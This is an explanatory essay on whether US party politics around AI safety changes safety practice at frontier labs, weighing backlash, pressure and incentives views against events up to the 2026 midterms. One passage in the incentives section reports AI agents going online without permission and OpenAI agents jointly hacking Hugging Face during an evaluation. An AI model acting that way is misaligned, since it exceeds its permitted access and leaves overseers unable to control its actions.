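# Whether party politics around AI safety affects safety work at AI labs

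## What counts as partisan, and what counts as safety practice

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Much of it happens inside labs, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI that develop the most capable ("frontier") models. In the United States, Congress, the White House and election campaigns have also taken up AI safety, so Republicans and Democrats can take sides on it. If voters or officials come to see AI safety as a cause of the left or of the right, does a lab test its models differently before release, staff its safety teams differently, or publish different research?

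Journalists, pollsters and politicians use both "partisan" and "safety" loosely. In 2025, Gallup asked about rules for "AI safety and data security" in the same question, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). By "safety", some politicians mean protecting children from chatbots. A lab could fully address that concern without changing its work on loss of control.

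### Three things that people call partisan

An invented country has two parties, the Blues and the Greens, and a lab called Northgate. The country is considering a rule that outside experts must test every frontier model before release.

In one version of this country, 75% of Blue voters and 40% of Green voters want the rule, but legislators have never discussed it and nobody associates Northgate with either party, so only the voters are divided by party. In a second version, 65% of each party's voters want the rule, but nearly every Blue legislator votes for it and nearly every Green legislator votes against it, so only the legislators are divided. In a third, voters and legislators of both parties support the rule equally, but Northgate's founder gives money to Blue candidates, so Green commentators start to call Northgate a Blue company. The lab then has a party label even though the parties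 don't disagree about testing.

Political scientists already separate the first two cases. The review *Putting the affect into affective polarisation* distinguishes mass polarization, among citizens, from elite polarization, among politicians and parties. *Do Polarization Narratives Apply to Politics on the Periphery?*, a study of Atlantic Canada that also draws on American work, reports that research supports elite polarization much better than mass polarization, since only a minority of people hold views consistently at one end of the political spectrum.

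American politics has an example of each case. For voters, Gold cites a Pew survey from late 2025 in which nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Politicians are more divided by party. Before the 2026 midterms, the Washington news outlet NOTUS sorted 256 members of Congress by their public statements and bills. It classed nearly 70% of the Republicans as generally positive toward AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats as generally critical. Fewer than 15% of either party were classed the opposite way. The sorting was subjective, as its author concedes, and about a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" after she asked members whether they agreed. It also measured attitudes to AI in general. A senator who wanted faster permits for AI infrastructure would probably have counted as positive, whatever he thought about testing models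 for dangerous abilities.

Humans First is an example of a group with a party label. It describes itself as a grassroots conservative organization, has a longtime Tea Party figure as its chair, and protests against data centers. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* reports that conservative outlets have disavowed it and that it faces accusations of being a front for the left.

### Four terms from political science

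Issue polarization is a growing gap between the positions that two parties' supporters, or their politicians, take on one issue. *The evolving study of political polarization* (Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from affective polarization, which is hostility toward people of the other party. For example, a Republican can be hostile toward Democrats and still agree with them about testing AI models.

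The gap between the parties can widen without anyone changing their mind about AI, if people move to the party that shares their views. Political scientists call this partisan sorting. Suppose two parties have 100 voters each, and 50 in each favor mandatory testing. If 20 supporters of testing leave the first party for the second, and 20 opponents go the other way, support falls to 30% in the first party and rises to 70% in the second. The parties are now 40 points apart, but 100 of the 200 voters still favor testing. Erdogan and colleagues also describe false polarization, the belief that two groups differ more than they do. A lab's executives could respond to an exaggerated split too, since they act on what they believe about voters and officials.

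Salience is how much weight people give an issue, not which side they take. Pollsters usually measure it by asking for the most important problem facing the country. Good Authority (2024), a site where political scientists explain their research, notes the objection that this question may confuse an issue's importance with how much of a problem people think it is. Asking people directly how much they care about an issue is also flawed, because they can call every issue very important. In one midterm exit poll, cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote. That wording doesn't separate voters angry about electricity bills from voters afraid of losing control of AI.

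A party cue is a signal that a party or its leaders support or oppose something, which supporters may then follow. *Physiological Responses and Partisan Bias* reviews experiments in which people's opinions of a policy proposal changed when researchers told them where the parties stood. The size of this effect varies a great deal. To find out why, Tappin and Mckay (2026) ran two large experiments, reported in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*. They found that information about the policy itself weakened the cue's effect, while effortful thinking alone did not. If that holds for AI, cues should have the most influence on proposals that few voters know anything about, which include most rules for frontier models.

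Framing is presenting an issue so that some considerations stand out over others. The standard account, *Framing* (Entman, 1993), lists four things a frame can do: define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. It illustrates the power of frames with an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people that a disease would kill 600 and offered two programs. 72% chose the first program when it was described as certain to save 200 people, but only 22% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die. Politicians can also frame an AI-run cyberattack in different ways. One can present it as a careless company's fault and call for outside audits, while another can present it as a warning of what China might do and call for faster American development.

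### The four parts of safety practice

Safety practice is what a lab does about safety: its written commitments, its release and training decisions, its staffing and its published research. Outsiders can see more of some of these than others.

Written commitments are the easiest safety practices to track. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its framework for managing catastrophic risk from its models, is public and now in its third version, so anyone can compare versions to see which promises the company added, weakened or dropped. Joint pledges can be compared in the same way. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Donald Trump in September 2026 was voluntary and dealt largely with measures such as internal and external audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). However, readers can't tell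 from these documents whether staff keep to them when a launch date is near.

Release and training decisions cover whether to start or pause a training run, which tests a model must pass, when to release it and to whom. Release dates, limits on access, and system cards, the reports in which a lab describes a model's tests, are public. Outsiders learn of a delay or a pause only if the lab announces it or somebody leaks it, and they may never learn that a lab decided not to build a model. Counting tests can also mislead, because a lab could run more tests than it did a year ago and understand its model less well. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models become more powerful.

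Outsiders can record who joins or leaves a lab, which teams it merges or closes, and what departing researchers choose to say. They seldom learn how much computing power a safety team gets or whether its head can stop a launch, though both may be better signs of the lab's priorities than headcount.

Published research seems the easiest to measure because anyone can count papers and sort them by topic and author, but a fall in the count has at least two possible explanations. The lab may be doing less safety research, or it may be doing as much and keeping more of it private for commercial or security reasons.

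Any of the four can change for reasons unrelated to party politics, such as a rival's launch, a need for revenue or a new technical finding. If a lab rewrites a commitment a month after an election, the dates show only that one event followed the other. The company's own explanation is some evidence, but companies have an interest in which explanation the public believes. To show that politics caused the change, one would want internal documents, testimony from the people who made the decision, or a comparison with a similar lab that did not face the same political pressure.

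### From a public association to a lab's decision

The longest path from party politics to a lab has four stages:

public association → politicians' incentives → government action → lab decision

AI safety starts to become partisan when voters connect it with one party, which changes what a politician gains or loses by supporting it. After the midterms, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) described the Democratic victory as a warning to politicians who align themselves with the AI industry. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research center, told NOTUS that the industry's campaign money also affects members of Congress.

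Politicians with an incentive may then pass safety rules or preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state laws on AI. They may also issue subpoenas, award or withhold contracts, and change the mission of a federal agency. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), expects the new Congress to ask how developers test models before release and monitor them afterwards. It is less certain that Congress can legislate. Democrats plan many AI bills for January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), but a Republican president would have to sign them or Congress would have to override his veto.

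At the last stage, the lab chooses its response. It may change its tests, change only the wording of its policies, lobby against the measure, or do nothing. Hashim (2026) forecasts most of the path in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. Hashim expects Democratic gains to make a strong frontier-AI law more likely, and expects AI companies to soften their opposition to regulation because they are wary of upsetting Congress and are preparing for a possible Democratic president. This forecast is about lobbying, and a lab that stops fighting a testing law may keep running the same tests.

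Partisan influence need not start with the public. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, told NOTUS that Trump's decision to take a hands-off approach at the beginning of his term "really set things back in Congress". In that account, a president's position influenced legislators without voters changing their views first. Influence can also run from a lab to the public, when a company's conduct or its executives' donations lead people to associate it with a party.

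Party politics can affect a lab through customers, recruits, donors and employees, without any government action. A business may avoid a supplier that its own customers regard as partisan. A researcher may turn down a job at a company whose politics she dislikes. Donors can fund, or stop funding, outside groups that press labs for stricter practice, and a donor who also runs a lab can cause it to be associated with a party. Miller and colleagues report that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million, primarily to Republican campaigns. Employees can petition, leak or resign, and managers who fear a quarrel among staff may avoid a subject that has become associated with a party.

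Any of these people might agree with the lab about policy. A Green business might drop Northgate even if it wants exactly the testing that Northgate does.

### From the House task force to the 2026 midterms

In February 2024, the leaders of both parties in the House of Representatives could still act together on AI. That month, Speaker Mike Johnson's office (2024) announced a bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence with twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat. The task force would write a report but draft no legislation, according to GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force*. Earlier efforts to pass AI laws had stalled, according to Reuters' *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024).

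The task force delivered its 253-page report, with 66 key findings, on December 17, 2024. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) counts 89 recommendations, while Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* counts 85. Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action* described the report as favoring a light touch and flexible rules for each sector. In the joint announcement from Hakeem Jeffries's office, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), Johnson stressed American leadership, Jeffries, the Democratic leader, stressed guardrails against "bad actors", and Lieu called the report "only the first step". The two parties had agreed on a direction without having to vote on binding duties for labs.

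The main events that followed were these:

- 2025: The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). WilmerHale reports that it has since changed its name again.
- Summer 2025: The Senate rejected, by 99 votes to 1, a House Republican proposal to block most state and local AI rules for ten years.
- August 2025: Leading the Future, a pro-industry network of super PACs, began work, according to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.
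- November 2025: The network chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator and the author of a state AI safety bill, as Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, reported.
- December 2025: Leading the Future (2025) announced its first midterm advertisements. By then a former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one had founded Public First, a rival network that supports AI regulation.
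- June 2026: Bores lost a Democratic congressional primary, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) records. Obernolte introduced a bill on frontier-model safety.
- September 2026: Trump and six technology executives signed their voluntary accord.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats won the House and the Senate, as Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reported the next morning.

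## Three views of how party politics affects the labs

By late 2026, people who follow AI policy held three main views on whether party politics changes what labs do about safety. On the backlash view, linking AI safety with one party makes the other party hostile to it, which stalls laws and leaves labs with less reason to take burdensome precautions. On the pressure view, a fight between the parties helps when most voters already favor the disputed policy, because the fight draws attention to the politicians who oppose that policy. On the incentives view, labs respond to competitors, accidents, customers and the law, and which party the public associates with AI safety matters little.

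People who argue for the backlash and pressure views write mostly about laws and presidents. Both arguments also depend on how politics affects a lab's decisions, which their supporters tend to leave implicit.

### The backlash view

1. AI safety can become identified with one party, because its demands already resemble that party's and because companies that would bear the costs encourage the association.
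2. Politicians and voters of the other party then oppose safety measures that they would otherwise have accepted.
3. Congress can't pass lasting safety law, since most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and a law that one party passes alone may not survive a change of power.
4. Without such a law, or a shared expectation that one is coming, labs lose cover for costly precautions. *(Most open to doubt)*
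5. Labs therefore weaken their commitments, shorten their tests or spend less on safety research.

Cover means a reason executives can give investors for spending money that rivals don't. Suppose that Northgate, the invented lab, tests each model for eight weeks before release and a rival tests for two. If both finish training a model on the same day, Northgate releases its model six weeks later. A law requiring eight weeks of testing would remove that gap. Northgate's managers may accept the delay while both parties praise testing and a law looks likely. The delay becomes harder to defend if one party starts to call testing a plot by the other.

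People who hold this view often compare AI safety with public health. Americans once treated disease control as largely nonpartisan, but the parties now fight over it bitterly. If one party came to oppose AI safety on principle, safety rules would last only while the other party governed, and labs might build their most dangerous systems when the rules were not in force.

The comparison supports premise 2 better than premise 4. Vaccine makers still have to run clinical trials because federal law required trials long before vaccines became a partisan issue. Congress has passed no comparable law for frontier models. So the comparison may be a better argument for passing a law early than for keeping AI out of politics forever.

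Gun control is a more mixed precedent. Until the late 1970s, Americans discussed it mainly as a matter of crime prevention. At its 1977 convention in Cincinnati, the National Rifle Association turned from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms, and guns later became a central partisan issue. Some states have since let people carry guns without a permit, while others have passed red-flag laws, which let courts take guns from people they consider dangerous. This resembles what the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call punctuated equilibrium, in which a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups makes minor changes to policy for long periods, until a crisis or a movement brings the issue into general politics and policy changes abruptly. If AI follows that pattern, politicization would make the law less predictable but not always weaker.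 One strict state could also change a lab's practices everywhere, because the lab sells much the same model in every state, whereas a state's gun law doesn't bind gun owners elsewhere.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *AI safety can't afford a second cause*, concentrates on how AI safety could come to be seen as partisan. Demands to regulate technology companies already sound left-wing, and industries with money at stake can reinforce that impression, as they did with climate policy. Bipartisan support is therefore "an unstable equilibrium" that takes constant effort to maintain. Advocates can also make the cause look partisan by campaigning on unrelated issues. The essay gives the example of an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035 and campaigns to deflect it, but also posts constantly about zoning reform, which would lead her audience to doubt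 her warning. By this reasoning, people in AI safety should argue in public about licensing, treaties and control of computing power, which their cause requires, but keep quiet about housing and immigration.

In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht applies the same worry to donations. Many employees of frontier labs care about AI safety and will become rich when their companies go public. Leicht warns that if their donations go to a few conspicuous groups, the spending could provoke opponents and "burn the entire issue area". He wants them to fund a wide range of groups that can reach candidates of both parties. He points to a draft bill of nearly 300 pages from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would write the most ambitious state rules for frontier AI into federal law and strengthen CAISI, in exchange for preempting many state laws. Such a deal is hard to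 make once either party sees AI safety as the other party's issue.

President Trump has shown the hostility that premise 2 describes. In September 2026 he called concern about AI a hoax by the "Radical Left" and compared it with global warming, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning* (2026). But the president's posts don't show that the rest of his party agrees. The Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a Trump loyalist, spoke at the same Washington meeting that month and both called for laws to slow AI down. One reader of the LessWrong essay objected that AI safety might divide nationalists from internationalists instead of left from right, and noted that almost half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, support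 action on climate change.

Bipartisan support also requires concessions. Brad Carson, a founder of Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation with Anthropic's backing, told the Hindustan Times that supporters of a federal law may have to compromise on how easily the government could shut down a dangerous model. They may also have to compromise on whether a bill should cover only existential risks or also matters such as liability and children's use of chatbots. A law that both parties accept could therefore require less of labs than a law that one party wrote alone, if that party had the votes to pass it.

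Premise 4 remains the weakest because labs have made safety commitments voluntarily. Anthropic published its first RSP in 2023, when no American law required one. Its executives may have thought precautions were necessary, or they may have expected regulation and wanted to shape it. A hostile party would remove their reason only in the second case.

### The pressure view

The journalist Garrison Lovely put the opposite case on November 30, 2026, four weeks after the midterms. Posting on LessWrong as garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, he addressed people who fear that partisan groups, or the donors who fund them, will turn the right against AI safety. Lovely agrees that such hostility would be bad. He doubts that partisan support produces it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

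1. Most Americans want the government to regulate AI companies aggressively.
2. When a politician adopts a popular position, the politician gains support and the position loses none.
3. Many of the largest audiences belong to partisan figures and organizations, so their support raises the salience of AI safety.
4. As salience rises, opposition costs officeholders so much support that they change their policy. *(Most open to doubt)*
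5. The government then makes labs take precautions that they would not take alone, up to a freeze on frontier development.

Lovely considers Trump "maybe the only truly necessary and sufficient actor" for a freeze or pause. Lovely favors supporting right-wing groups that worry about AI for the same reasons he favors supporting left-wing ones. He expects few groups to refuse a donor for also funding the other side, except perhaps when the donor is as famous a partisan as George Soros or Charles Koch.

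Others had already called for a more open fight. After Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* that few leaders were taking a strong stand. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a broad coalition that turns people's anxiety and anger into political action.

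Campaign groups have tried both bipartisan and partisan approaches. According to Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, the Public First network backs candidates of both parties because it wants both to champion AI safety. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which she classes as populist, want to make the AI industry's money a political liability and Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. Every candidate these two groups targeted in the general election lost, but most were Republicans in a Democratic wave, so Gage warns against crediting the groups' money.

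### Whether Lovely's examples carry over to AI

Lovely begins with tariffs and what he calls the "Minneapolis occupation", two policies on which he says Trump backed down in his second term. Both were unpopular, so he reasons that partisan criticism hurt Trump and helped his opponents.

In both cases, Trump faced other pressures besides criticism. He paused most of his new tariffs in April 2025 after stock and bond prices had fallen sharply. In Minneapolis, residents were mobilizing to help students and teachers who feared immigration agents, and the killing of a nurse, Alex Pretti, had drawn national coverage, including Crooked Media's *On the Ground in Minnesota* (2026). In each case, these pressures might have led Trump to change course even without the Democrats.

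With AI, the stock market would push Trump the other way. The Los Angeles Times column points out that AI companies are worth so much, and will soon make up so much of pension and retirement funds, that a fall in their value could cost ordinary voters money. Lovely himself thinks it will be "exceedingly difficult" to get Trump to do something Trump believes is bad for the market. The tariff case supports the narrower claim that Trump may drop an unpopular policy when critics and investors both want him to.

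The border example concerns whether an attack from one party drives its target further the other way. Republicans attacked President Joe Biden's unpopular handling of the border, and Lovely observes that this didn't make Biden want a looser border. Trump's conduct in September 2026 is harder to interpret. He answered calls for AI regulation with posts about a hoax, then signed the voluntary accord with technology executives later that month. Most voters also had an opinion on immigration, a familiar subject, but few have one on how a lab should test a model for dangerous abilities, so party cues have more room to shape their views.

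Lovely's best example is Flock Safety's cameras, which read license plates and let police search for a car's past movements. Lovely reports that when Sanders spoke out against the cameras, many people on the right shared his words and said they disliked him but agreed. Conservative organizations reacted similarly. *The One Thing Thomas Massie and Bernie Sanders Agree On*, from AMAC, a conservative group for older Americans, calls Sanders "far-left" but presents his concern as one that a Republican congressman shares.

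However, Sanders joined a campaign that already had support in both parties. By the time he promised a bill, Republican Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into Flock's data collection, and more than 100 cities and municipalities had dropped contracts with Flock or similar companies since the start of 2025, according to Truthout's *Sanders Vows to Introduce Legislation to Stop Flock's "AI Mass Surveillance"*. The episode is good evidence that a partisan figure need not spoil an issue both parties already care about, but it doesn't show that he could have built that agreement himself.

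The two sides also agreed more about the problem than about the remedy. Truthout's *Progressives and Republicans Introduce Competing Bills to Rein In Flock Cameras* compares the bills:

- Sanders and his Democratic allies would stop federal agencies from using the cameras and deny grants to local governments that allow them.
- Hawley would make police audit their searches and delete most data within ten days, but would let federal money continue to pay for cameras.
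- Representatives Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison, both Republicans, would cut off federal funds, with an exception for the southern border. Their bill had six Republican co-sponsors.

Trump wasn't persuaded either. He told reporters in September, "I like them", as Common Dreams' *Sanders and AOC Propose Crackdown on Flock Cameras* reported.

Voters can also judge license-plate cameras more easily than frontier models. *Bipartisan backlash against a technology that has been abused by law enforcement* (Meyer, 2026) cites an investigation that found at least 50 officers charged with or accused of unauthorized use, including stalking women. A driver can see a camera on her street and imagine somebody using it to follow her, but she can't watch a lab test whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. She would also struggle to tell a thorough test from a poor one.

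Lovely limits his claim to issues that have become as salient and popular as AI safety, "or at least regulating AI companies aggressively". Eight in ten Americans favor regulation even if it slows innovation, according to the Hindustan Times, but support is less certain when a question mentions foreign rivals. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether the country could accept slowing down and perhaps falling behind to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead.

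*AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026) describes AI as gaining salience faster than any other issue, but adds that people who care a lot about AI no longer tend to be those who know a lot about it. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more voters named corruption, the cost of living or the Iran war as a factor in the midterms than named AI and data centers.

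The dangers that labs' frontier tests look for make the least effective campaign message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future, came last in every demographic group. A party that wants votes therefore has good reason to campaign on chatbots and layoffs rather than on tests for dangerous abilities. The paper is more hopeful, arguing that concern about everyday harms can create demand for broader safeguards.

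In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht warns that once voters care strongly about AI, policy will depend on whether politicians can tie AI to a larger grievance, such as unemployment or corporate power, and on how voters feel about that grievance at the time. A recession could then lead to harsh AI laws even if AI had not caused it.

Leicht thinks public attention is more useful for blocking laws than for writing them. Nashville artists and people who fear human extinction both joined the campaigns against federal moratoriums on state AI laws. Opposition to the moratoriums was all they had to agree on, and they agree much less about what Congress should do instead. Leicht thinks frontier safety needs precise law, because clumsy rules could lead labs to keep their best models for internal use. He would rather see technical experts and legislators reach a compromise while few voters are watching.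 But he concedes that people who think disaster is very likely may reasonably prefer an unreliable chance of action to none.

If Leicht is right, premise 4 can be true while premise 5 is false. Officeholders would give in to the pressure but pass a law that does little for safety inside labs.

### The incentives view

1. Every safety precaution costs a lab money, computing power or time.
2. A lab pays that cost when it expects to avoid a larger one, such as an accident, a lost customer or a fine, and economizes when a competitor threatens to get ahead.
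3. The party that the public connects with AI safety changes none of these costs by itself.
4. Public opinion rarely changes the law enough to alter them. *(Most open to doubt)*
5. Safety practice therefore follows competitors, incidents, customers and law, and would look much the same if neither party had a position on AI.

People with little else in common hold parts of this view. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly on September 8, 2026. He accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). His complaint about competition applies whichever party is in power. A reader of *AI safety can't afford a second cause* similarly says that safety-minded people joined for-profit labs and the labs raced one another anyway.

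The order of events in 2026 gives this view some support. Over about two months, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had gone online without permission. OpenAI's agents had also worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face. Coxon then resigned, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other executives called for slower development. Neither party had to change its position first. But calling for a slowdown commits a lab to very little, and Texas Public Radio credits Coxon's claims, which he had repeated on prime-time television, with prompting the calls. The executives were therefore responding to publicity as well as to the incidents.

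Some critics suspect that the labs talk about safety to serve their own interests. Vice President JD Vance called executives' appeals for regulation a "Trojan horse", and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, spoke of an "orchestrated media campaign" to alarm the public, according to a Los Angeles Times column. The columnist rejects the idea that the warnings are a marketing ploy before the companies sell shares.

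A more specific suspicion is that regulation protects large companies from small ones. Gage attributes this belief to the network around Leading the Future, whose funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. For example, a compulsory $10 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a lab that earns $10 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million. The larger lab might welcome the rule simply because it burdens smaller competitors more.

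This could explain why a lab asks for rules, but it is little help in judging the lab's own tests. A lab that wants a testing law to keep out competitors has a reason to keep testing, since it would have to pass the tests too. The accusation also can't explain why the president of one leading lab funds a campaign against regulation while another lab funds a campaign for it. Because Vance and Sacks speak for or alongside a Republican president, their accusation is also part of the party conflict.

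The case for premise 4 is that large majorities want AI rules and Washington has not provided them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the 80% of Americans who told Gallup they wanted AI safety rules with federal policy that has removed barriers for industry. *The current AI strategic landscape*, also posted there, says the public is concerned while companies have cut safety funding and oppose serious regulation. The journalist Brian Merchant, quoted in Transformer, thinks a narrative of AI executives as "all but unaccountable to democratic constraints" has wide appeal. If that narrative is accurate, a party label on AI safety should have little effect on the executives.

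State laws are the main evidence against premise 4. California passed a law in 2025 that requires AI firms to report safety incidents within 15 days or face fines of up to $1 million, and New York followed three months later with a shorter deadline and larger fines, according to the Hindustan Times. Opposition from Leading the Future and others kept both laws weaker than they might have been. California's law didn't cover the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an evaluation. These gaps fit the incentives view, because a lab that responds only to legal duties will respond only to those that legislators manage to pass.

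Labs and their executives nevertheless spend heavily to influence who writes those duties. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, according to Gage. A company would have little reason to do that if it expected elections not to change the law. The federal government is also one of the labs' customers. A supporter of the incentives view can accept all this and still argue that the label matters only when it changes a statute, a contract or a sale.

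### What each view predicts

| View | When safety practice changes | Direction of the change | Differences between labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlash | After leaders of one party turn against AI safety, or after that party takes power | Weaker commitments, shorter tests, less safety research | Labs that depend most on the hostile party's goodwill cut most |
| Pressure | After voters pay more attention and opponents of regulation begin to lose support, usually once a law passes or looks likely | Stronger precautions, especially against harms that voters know about | Well-known labs move first, and a law then brings the others into line |
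| Incentives | After a competitor's release, an accident, a large contract or a new legal duty, with no separate effect from elections | Weaker when competition grows, stronger after accidents and new laws | Labs with similar customers and competitors behave alike, whatever their party ties |

Some outcomes would fit two views. If labs test more after Congress passes a law, supporters of the pressure view can credit the campaign to pass it, and supporters of the incentives view can credit the law itself. If a lab weakens a commitment soon after a hostile president takes office and a competitor releases a better model, the backlash and incentives views both explain it.

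The disagreement comes down to four cruxes:

- **Whether a party label reduces support.** The backlash view needs people to turn against a safety measure because the other party has adopted it. The pressure view needs popular measures to survive that.
- **Whether support covers specific rules.** Voters who want regulation in general may not want a particular limit on frontier models once they hear that China could gain from it.
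- **Whether pressure produces relevant law.** Politicians could answer public anger with laws on data centers and children's chatbots that require nothing new of a lab's tests, releases or training runs.
- **Whether politics alone changes a lab's decision.** The backlash view needs a lab to drop a precaution because it has lost political cover, even though its competitors, customers and legal duties are the same as before. Supporters of the incentives view expect that to be rare.

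## How politicians and the media have described AI risk

Politicians in both American parties call AI dangerous, but they often have different dangers in mind. Conservatives may worry that a chatbot will harm a child or suppress conservative opinions, while progressives may worry that a company will replace its staff or drive up electricity bills. In their frontier tests, labs check for other risks, such as whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Politicians can therefore argue about AI for years without asking a lab to change those tests.

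### Republican descriptions of the risk

Many Republicans in Congress care most about keeping the United States ahead of China in AI. Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky described AI to NOTUS as "a China issue", and Vince Fong of California said that more regulation now would stifle innovation. Industry campaigners make a similar argument. Josh Vlasto, spokesman for Leading the Future, asked Weigel whether people would rather have the United States or China in control of the technology. If falling behind is the main danger, spending eight weeks testing a model before its release makes the country less safe.

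*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, calls a broader version of this argument "AI nationalism". Speakers linked AI with American business, innovation and democracy, which made the technology harder to criticize. But fear of China can also support precautions, because a government that worries about Chinese espionage has a reason to make labs protect their models from theft.

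Many conservatives also suspect that companies build left-wing opinions into their chatbots, and Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in 2025. The suspicion has some basis. In a Washington Post test of popular chatbots on controversial political questions, ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments and Gemini gave arguments from both sides (Hindi, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*).

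Religious and family groups have different complaints. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told Weigel that Trump needed to hear from religious Americans, workers and the child-safety movement. Some of Trump's supporters also blame chatbots for loneliness among men and the decline of reading.

These complaints have divided the party, because they imply that technology companies are opponents of conservative families. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, treated the companies as partners and warned in November 2025 that a "reversal" of AI investment could cause a recession. Toscano called Sacks a representative of "Big Tech" whose interests conflicted with those of Trump's voters. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that the greatest risk was Chinese dominance of AI.

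Several well-known Republicans sided with the critics:

- Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri joined a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, in sponsoring a 2025 bill to keep AI companions away from minors. The two also proposed compulsory federal testing of the most advanced models.
- Steve Bannon signed a public statement in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.
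- Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida proposed parental controls on chatbots and limits on data centers, and he opposed federal preemption.
- Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a representative from Georgia, also opposed preemption, on the ground that states must keep the right to make their own laws.

Hawley's testing bill and the ban Bannon wanted would directly affect frontier development, but most of what DeSantis and Greene wanted would not. Populist hostility to technology companies can help frontier safety by blocking federal preemption of state AI laws, even when the populists have no particular interest in frontier models.

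### Democratic descriptions of the risk

Democrats talk most readily about corporate power. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut said that the AI industry "controls this White House", according to Weigel. Weigel also compares Democrats' attacks on unsafe chatbots for children with the campaigns against tobacco companies in the 1990s. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio complained to NOTUS about the concentration of wealth, the cost of data centers and chatbots that say dangerous things to children. This framing suits an opposition party because technology executives have publicly associated themselves with Trump.

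Politicians also describe AI as a threat to jobs. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. A few months later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium on new data centers (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026, *Meeting the Coming Wave*). A moratorium would slow frontier development by limiting computing power, but it wouldn't specify how labs should test the models they could still train.

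AI's energy use has become a partisan dispute. Senator Alan Armstrong, an Oklahoma Republican, told NOTUS that some Democrats were convincing themselves that AI raises utility bills and that climate change matters more than winning the AI race. Progressives have also long been concerned about discrimination, pointing to facial recognition that leads to wrongful arrests and software that turns down mortgage applicants of color.

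People who work on AI's present harms sometimes charge that talk of extinction distracts from them. They argue that an executive who tells senators that AI may one day end humanity is also advertising how powerful his product will be, and that the senators then spend the hearing on a possible future instead of on people whom software has already harmed. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* makes the related argument that industry's predictions substituted for evidence in the Senate hearings, and that promises of vast future capabilities made present harms look small.

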